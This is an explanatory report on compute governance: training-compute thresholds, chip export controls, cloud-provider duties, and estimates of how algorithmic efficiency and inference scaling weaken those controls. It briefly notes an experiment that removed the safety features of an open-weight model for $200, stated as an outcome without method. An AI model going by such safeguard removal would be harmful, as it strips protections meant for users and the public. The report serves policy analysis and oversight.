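# How algorithmic efficiency and inference compute affect training-compute thresholds, chip controls and the regulation of AI companies

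## Why governments regulate AI through computing power

Compute governance steers artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. It takes two main forms. A compute threshold is an amount of training arithmetic above which a model falls under legal duties or a ban, and the European Union's AI Act contains one. Chip controls are export and access rules that limit who may buy or rent advanced AI chips, and the United States has applied them to China since October 2022. Together, these make up the upstream controls on AI, which act on the inputs to a model. Governments can also use lab-layer regulation, which requires the companies that develop and release models to test, report, keep their systems secure or obtain approval before a release.

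Two technical trends challenge upstream controls. First, training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing each year because researchers find better algorithms, data and training methods, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Second, finished models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and thresholds that measure training don't count this computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained strong models under American chip controls, brought both trends to wide public attention.

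### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions with billions of coefficients, called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference, and each new token requires another pass through the network.

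Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. A chip's speed is a separate measure, given in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled.

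Definitions of training compute differ. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the AI Act also counts post-training and the generation of synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended leaving out post-training, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That reason has become weaker as developers have used more of their compute for reinforcement learning, and the wider definition is now more accurate.

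### Two rules of thumb

For most language models a short formula gives the training compute closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used it to study how models improve with size, and the European Commission (2025) repeats it in its guidelines on the AI Act. The six comes from counting. Each token that passes forward through the network meets each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass to work out how to change the parameters. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains, the backward pass takes two calculations, each as large as the forward one. One finds how the error changes with the parameters, the other how it changes with the network's intermediate values, which the earlier layers need for their own corrections.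 That adds 4 FLOP. A finished model needs only the forward pass:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, so the developer can produce 30 billion such answers before inference has used as much compute as training. If the model instead generates 20,000 tokens for each question, most of them reasoning that the user may never see, the compute per question rises twentyfold, and inference compute equals training compute after 1.5 billion questions.

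Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer has several parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, instead of one large block. A router sends each token to only a few experts. Because the others do no arithmetic for that token, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts only the parameters active for each token. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, takes 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same text and 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token to run. It has four times the parameters of the first model but needs two fifths of the arithmetic. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate its training compute tenfold.

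Both formulas leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This hardly matters for short texts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts attention at typically less than 10% of the total computation. But attention's share grows with the length of the text, and *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that in a large model it exceeds all other computation at around 64,000 tokens. The formula for inference therefore understates the computation needed for very long reasoning.

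Training compute can also be calculated without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The European Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of peak, 10,000 of these chips would train the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in about two and a half weeks. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The chip-based method is particularly useful for enforcement because a data centre's owner can do this calculation from its own records and compare the result with what the developer reported.

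### From chipmaker to user

All this arithmetic happens on physical machines that very few companies can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government with power over any of these firms can require a licence for each export, or refuse it. The American rules of October 2022 covered both the chips and the equipment for making them. The paper also examines an international register of AI chips, which would let authorities track the chips after they are sold.

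Cloud providers, which come next, fill data centres with chips and rent them out. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government could require such firms to protect the models on their machines, record how much compute each customer used, check customers' identities and claims, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do much the same under money-laundering law. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell a large training run from inference, and measure its compute, with information they mostly hold already. But a provider cannot see which data went into the training, or whether anyone ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code. President Biden's Executive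 Order 14110 of 2023 directed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on taking office.

When a government regulates an AI company, it can ask about the model itself. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, and order a company to reduce a risk or recall the model. Since August 2026, it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

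A single firm can own more than one of these links. Google designs its own chips, rents out part of its compute and trains its Gemini models on another part. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic, long a customer of the cloud companies, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Heim and colleagues want the duties of a cloud provider to also cover a company's use of its own compute, because otherwise it could escape those duties by not listing itself as a customer.

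Governments can also regulate users, the last link in the chain, by forbidding particular uses and holding people liable for harm. Regulation in most industries focuses mainly on users, but Sastry and colleagues doubted that this would be enough to address the most severe risks from AI. A single copy of a model runs on modest hardware, so the authorities may never find it, and if someone uses it to design a pathogen, the design can spread far beyond the machine. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, make the problem harder. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

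### The case for compute as a handle

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are out, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can keep other people from using them and inspectors can count them. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. By 2024 they drew tens of megawatts of power and filled buildings visible in satellite images, although a determined government could put one underground. Even outsiders can form a rough picture of how chips are used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

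Heim and Koessler made the more specific case for thresholds, and much of it is about timing. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and has to know its size to budget for it, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A regulator can therefore require strong security before there are any parameters to steal. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, so a high threshold covers companies that can afford to comply and leaves out universities and small firms. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under it, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer may be able to adjust a model's benchmark score without changing much else.

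The weak point in regulating AI through compute is that compute predicts danger only roughly. Measured relationships called scaling laws show that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less evenly, and the harm an ability causes depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want thresholds to serve as an initial filter to select models for closer study, with evaluations determining most of the precautions. Some models fall below any plausible threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues concede that a dangerous model trained with so little compute would require other policies.

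They also named the conditions their case depends on. Compute rules work best when a capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and the work needs a large data centre. They saw all three conditions slowly weakening. In response, they distinguished absolute capability from relative capability. A fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's in 2023, gets cheaper to reproduce every year, and in time many people can afford it. But the strongest model of the day still takes an enormous cluster, and so remains within a regulator's reach, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.

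The value of controlling the largest computing clusters depends on what a government fears. If it fears a rival's lead, as in a military contest, this control remains useful even as last year's models spread. But control can only delay the spread of a fixed ability, such as enough skill in biology to help a novice make a pathogen, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the cost of that ability falls.

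### Leverage and how governments lose it

Governments have leverage over an AI developer when they can change what it is able to do or what it is required to do. Chip controls mostly affect what a developer can do, while training-compute thresholds and duties placed on AI companies affect its obligations.

A control may lose coverage, meaning that it no longer applies to dangerous models. This can happen with a fixed compute threshold, because a developer who learns to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute falls below the threshold without trying to evade it. A control may also keep its coverage but stop slowing anyone down. An export ban can still apply in full to a foreign lab that now needs so few chips that the ban hardly slows it. Finally, a control may become unenforceable because the authorities cannot detect a breach or reach whoever committed it. Smugglers may have moved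 the chips, a developer may have split its training among many small data centres, or thousands of people may already have copies of the model.

These failures need different remedies. Legislators can redraw a threshold that no longer covers what it was meant to cover. If an export ban causes no delay even though everyone obeys it, adding customs inspectors will not help.

Lab-layer regulation can fail in the same ways. A duty that begins when a company puts a model on the market doesn't cover a model the company uses only in-house. A fine may be too small to change a company's plans, and a regulator in Brussels has little power over a developer that does no business in Europe. The two layers are also linked. The AI Act relies on a compute threshold to identify most of the developers that owe its heaviest duties, so if the threshold misses a model, those duties may not apply to its developer,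 however sound they are.

The question, then, is whether cheaper training and longer inference weaken upstream controls faster than they weaken lab-layer regulation.

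## How fast the training compute for a given capability is falling

The training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. The factor by which it falls in a year is called the catch-up efficiency rate. If one developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score on a test, and a year later another developer needs only 10²⁴, the rate is 10× a year. Most estimates for language models lie between 3× and 20× a year, with wide margins of error. The compute needed for a capability would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3×, and in less than two and a half years at 20×.

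### Effective compute

Researchers measure better methods in units of compute. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by its efficiency gain over the methods of some baseline year:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as the baseline. The effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer using the baseline methods would need that much to train an equally capable model. Growth rates multiply in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from larger hardware investments and 3× from algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25× a year, which it rounds down to 10×.

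The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, such a method shifts the line to the left without changing its slope. Some of the most important methods change the slope, so the proportion of compute they save varies with scale. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, also fits the formula badly. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, it reduces the compute needed to reach a capability level that a larger model has already reached. But a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP can't use it to train a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

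### Two ways of estimating the gain

One method follows the cheapest models. The researcher picks a score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before, and plots the compute of these models against their release dates. A straight line through the points gives the rate:

log₁₀(least compute) = a − b × years

The catch-up efficiency rate is then 10ᵇ, so a slope of b = 0.5 means about 3.2× a year and b = 1 means 10×. Hernandez and Brown made this kind of comparison for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

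Few models set a record at any one score, so a single unusual model can change the line's slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho calculates that a line through those two models falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year. Most of the difference in compute presumably reflects how the two companies trained their models, since researchers can't have learned so much in a month.

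The result also depends on whose models the researcher includes. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. In data from October 2022 to March 2025, the compute required fell 50-fold among ten large developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

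The other method fits a statistical model to every available system, including those that set no record. Mertens and colleagues used 809 language models and this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here β measures how much extra compute raises the score, and the period effect measures how much better later models do with the same compute. Dividing the second by the first converts the improvement into compute:

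efficiency gain = 10^(period effect ÷ β)

Their β is 0.789. The period effect is 0.692 for models from July 2024 to March 2025, compared with models from the year to September 2023. Dividing the period effect by β gives 0.877, so the gain is 10^0.877, or 7.5×. That is about 3.4× a year between the midpoints of the two periods.

Ho concedes that his earlier study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, an equation that ignores these differences attributes some of the methods' gains to compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that faults of this kind could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much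 as nine times slower than Ho's study found.

Even with developer effects added, it remains uncertain how fast the training compute for a given capability is falling. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the entire gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. When they kept only the 122 models from large developers, the gain shrank to about 2.2×, and the margin of error was wide enough to include the possibility of no gain.

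Both methods are also less reliable for post-training, because companies rarely publish how much compute it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, meaning that their underlying networks predicted unseen text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. An estimate based on pre-training loss misses this improvement. An estimate based on the capability score includes it, but understates the training compute if it leaves out reinforcement learning. Models like o3 also compute for longer when they answer, so greater compute during use offsets some of the apparent saving in training. Finally, developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which inflates any estimate that relies on those tests.

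### The estimates

The most widely used figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This is about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the estimate as a reference point. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, close to the narrower interval. The study predates reasoning models and excludes post-training.

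Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from post-training. For each of several score levels, he drew a separate trend line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on a weighted average of the lines. The median is the better guide to his data because the average is raised by a single level, whose line falls 30,000× a year. Without that level, the weighted average is about 25×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

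Ho reviewed these and other studies for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, counting all training compute, was 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that so many approaches would point to rapid gains by coincidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 of 2020 but does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From this Ho derives a gain of 2× to 5× a year, which supports the lower part of his range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, draws on the same literature and cites a range of 3× to 60×.

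Experiments that train models with old and new methods side by side give lower figures than comparisons of published models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared network designs this way and extrapolated the results to larger runs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Both studies used very small models, and neither covered post-training.

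| Source | Evidence | Fall in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) |
| Scher (2025) | cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | median 16×, weighted mean about 60× |
| Epoch AI | judgement from a review, February 2026 | 10× (80% range 2× to 50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, no reasoning models | about 3.4×, from shared progress alone |
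| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest come from small models and exclude distillation and reinforcement learning, while the highest come from the years in which developers adopted both. Scher's and Ho's figures are more useful to a regulator who wants to know when followers will match a particular model, because followers can use every available shortcut. A rate of about 10× is a reasonable working assumption, provided that plans also work at 3× and 50×.

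A single company can also be far ahead of the field. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) presents a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. Training it took around half the compute of GPT-3, or about $500,000 on current chips. The advantage depends on the rival and the test. On mathematical reasoning, it was 127× over DeepSeek's model but 15× over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. These ratios compare companies rather than years, so they don't give an annual rate, but they do show how far compute requirements could fall if Magic's methods became common.

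### Catching up and moving the frontier

Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the capability is possible, can read some of the methods, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier is a separate matter and harder to measure. Measuring how much improved methods have helped the strongest models would require testing the methods of 2023 at the scale of 2026, and nobody has run that experiment.

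OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly they predict text, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses these data to present a calculation made at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This acceleration is at the frontier, and larger training runs may have caused part of it, so it doesn't show a sevenfold rise in the catch-up efficiency rate. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), attributed the jump to timing in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and quickly increased the size of its runs. If so, part of the jump came from clearing a backlog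 and wouldn't be repeated.

Mertens and colleagues found that better methods drove most of the progress below the frontier, as the 50-fold fall in the training compute needed for the 15% score shows. At the frontier, they attributed 80–90% of performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period and the best of their last. This probably overstates the role of compute. They started from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023, and the compute figure for their end point, GPT-4.5, is an outside estimate. They also left out reasoning models, whose gains depend less on the size of the pre-training run. The contrast between progress at and below the frontier is more secure, since compute remained the main source of frontier progress when they removed the models with the most doubtful estimates.

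*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training-compute requirements. More actors can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and an actor with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). Those with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first.

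Suppose a capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the catch-up efficiency rate is 10× a year. Heim and Koessler priced that much compute at about $70 million in 2024. At constant chip prices, the same capability would cost $7 million after one year and $70,000 after three, which many university groups could afford. If the leader gets the full benefit of the same methods and still spends $70 million, its effective compute rises a thousandfold over those three years, to 10²⁹ FLOP.

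However, the leader may not get the full benefit of efficiency gains. Distillation strengthens the access effect but does little for the performance effect, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. But methods that work best in large training runs favour the leader. How far followers close the gap depends on which methods produce the efficiency gains.

### What drives the gain

It is not entirely clear where these gains come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho doubts that changes to the network could explain a gain that large and gives more weight to data and scale.

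Developers at first trained on lightly filtered web pages. They now select, clean and rewrite text, and generate synthetic data for the abilities they want. Patel and Han tested how much compute the public part of this effort saved. They trained models with each year's recipe on each year's dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both changes together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate savings.

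Those results may not hold for large models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from careful data selection, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to network design were meant to keep large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that an experiment with small models does not measure. The study also did not test synthetic data. Ho still thinks data better explains recent progress, because capabilities had kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute.

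Distillation can appear to save a great deal of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured has a similar problem, because its end point is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down and distilling a larger model. A follower still saves compute if another developer has already trained the larger model.

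The third driver is scale. Some methods save a great deal of compute in large training runs but little or nothing in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, in which the gain is 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. As developers increase their training compute, such a method saves more even if nobody improves it, and this appears in the data as a rise in efficiency.

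Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in experiments by taking a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and reversing improvements one by one. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the earlier switch to Transformers from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before 2017, they gave an efficiency gain of 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had found for 2012–2023.

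The gap narrowed when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training run. In an earlier version of their results, which Epoch AI quotes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In the current version, the figures are 7.9 and 29 times. In both versions, the advantage roughly quadruples as compute grows thirtyfold.

Extending that trend to modern models is risky. The two earlier figures imply that the advantage grows about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, which would make it roughly 14,000× at 10²³ FLOP. But the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this estimate assumes that the trend holds over a further millionfold increase in compute. If the growth exponent were 10% lower or higher, the estimate would be about 7,000× or 26,000×. The trend could also change at untested scales, and researchers have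 spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers.

In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute they assign to a notable 2023 model, and find a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from what they call Chinchilla rebalancing, after a 2022 DeepMind model. Developers had been spending most of their extra compute on more parameters, and the Chinchilla study showed that they should increase parameters and training data equally. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of progress might amount to only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

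Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2×. Some of the historical rate may therefore reflect growing training budgets rather than new discoveries. Davidson thinks this matters less for measurements made inside AI companies, which probably compare their methods with those of a few months earlier.

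The evidence on scale is mixed for followers. If the main gains appear only in large runs, the compute needed for a capability can't keep falling at the same rate until a desktop machine can supply it. Yet Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings among small models. Data and distillation could explain this, since both help small models in particular.

### Whether limits on compute would slow the gain

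Researchers need compute to find better methods, so limiting their compute might also slow the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and records the speed of the hardware. It finds that limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

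Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no FLOP because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. Several of these still needed many chips at once because they spread training across a large cluster. One used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s, so a cap on hardware would have covered it even though a cap on total operations would not.

A count treats all innovations as equal, although a few matter far more than the rest. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and the Transformer contributed more. Developing it took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which would have stayed well within either cap. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP and would have exceeded the limit on operations.

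Newer innovations need more compute. Seven of the eight 2024 innovations in Barnett's list took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the requirement grew about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1×. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

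His figures leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests at full size. Those tests matter because many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, and some ideas from small experiments carry over to large models. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting parameters during training, came out of a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and developers later used it to train the much larger Kimi K2.

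In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) approached the same question by sorting innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested several of each on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each innovation, they divided the number of training steps the standard model needed to reach a given prediction error by the number the modified model needed. A result above 1 means the innovation saves compute.

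| Innovation | Type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The experiments confirm that some innovations save compute even in very small runs, but they are weaker evidence for the division into two groups. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half as the model grew, and neither of the dependent methods saved any compute even in the larger model. One result is also hard to explain. The larger model with sparse attention ended with a lower prediction error than the standard one, so its compute gain should have been above 1. The experiments also used only two model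 sizes, both tiny by current standards, so they can't show what happens at the frontier. In their review of earlier papers, Sanderson and colleagues did find larger gains from the dependent methods, including 20× to 50× for the Transformer, compared with about 1.7× each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings.

Limits on compute are therefore likely to hinder the use of the best methods more than their discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing in this case, capability eventually stops rising too, however good the algorithms become. But the paper suggests that researchers facing a lasting constraint might turn to algorithms that make better use of small training runs. A cap could then hold back the strongest models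 while reducing the training compute needed to match existing ones.

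## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A trained model often does better on a problem if it uses more compute before answering, so a developer can replace some training compute with inference compute. As a rough rule, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 at the same performance takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The rule holds better for some tasks than for others, and it fails once more inference compute adds little.

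The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), distinguishes two uses of extra inference compute. A company can use it at deployment, when the model answers a user, or during training, when a model reasons at length to produce data from which its successor learns. Extra compute at deployment adds to the cost of every use, whereas the developer pays for it only once in training, and the gain becomes part of the new model's parameters.

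### How longer computing improves answers

Apart from attention, a model does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. To answer a difficult problem in one word, it must do all the work in a single pass through its layers, but if it writes out intermediate steps first, later passes can build on earlier results. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way, including breaking a problem into parts and going back when a step is wrong. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests.

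Most of that gain came from longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared an ordinary model with the reasoning model made from it. Reinforcement learning improved scores somewhat at the same number of tokens, but it improved them much more by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many.

A user can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

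1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so these figures overstate the gain. Repetition doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem, or if there is no way to pick out the successful attempt. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but there is no such check for an essay.

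In a long agent run, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It might edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Each result becomes part of the text it processes next, so the extra tokens add new information as well as more reasoning. Jean-Stanislas Denain points out in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into a single pass.

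### The exchange rate

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10, and usually by no more than a factor of 100. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats this rule.

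Villalobos and Atkinson gave the example of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, which generates many programs and selects among them. It could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 30 times as much inference compute. Combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but combining more than two would rarely help further because they often work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace much more training on tasks where answers can be checked reliably with little compute. On those tasks, a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. They thought few economically important tasks were like this, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

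Ord turned such results into a formula in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the original version of his report:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference would have an effective training compute of 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model well below a compute threshold might therefore perform like one far above it. The result is sensitive to the coefficient of 0.7. In his 2025 report, Ord equates a tenfold increase in inference with 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, so the same model could perform like one trained with anything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula also assumes that the model can use all the extra inference.

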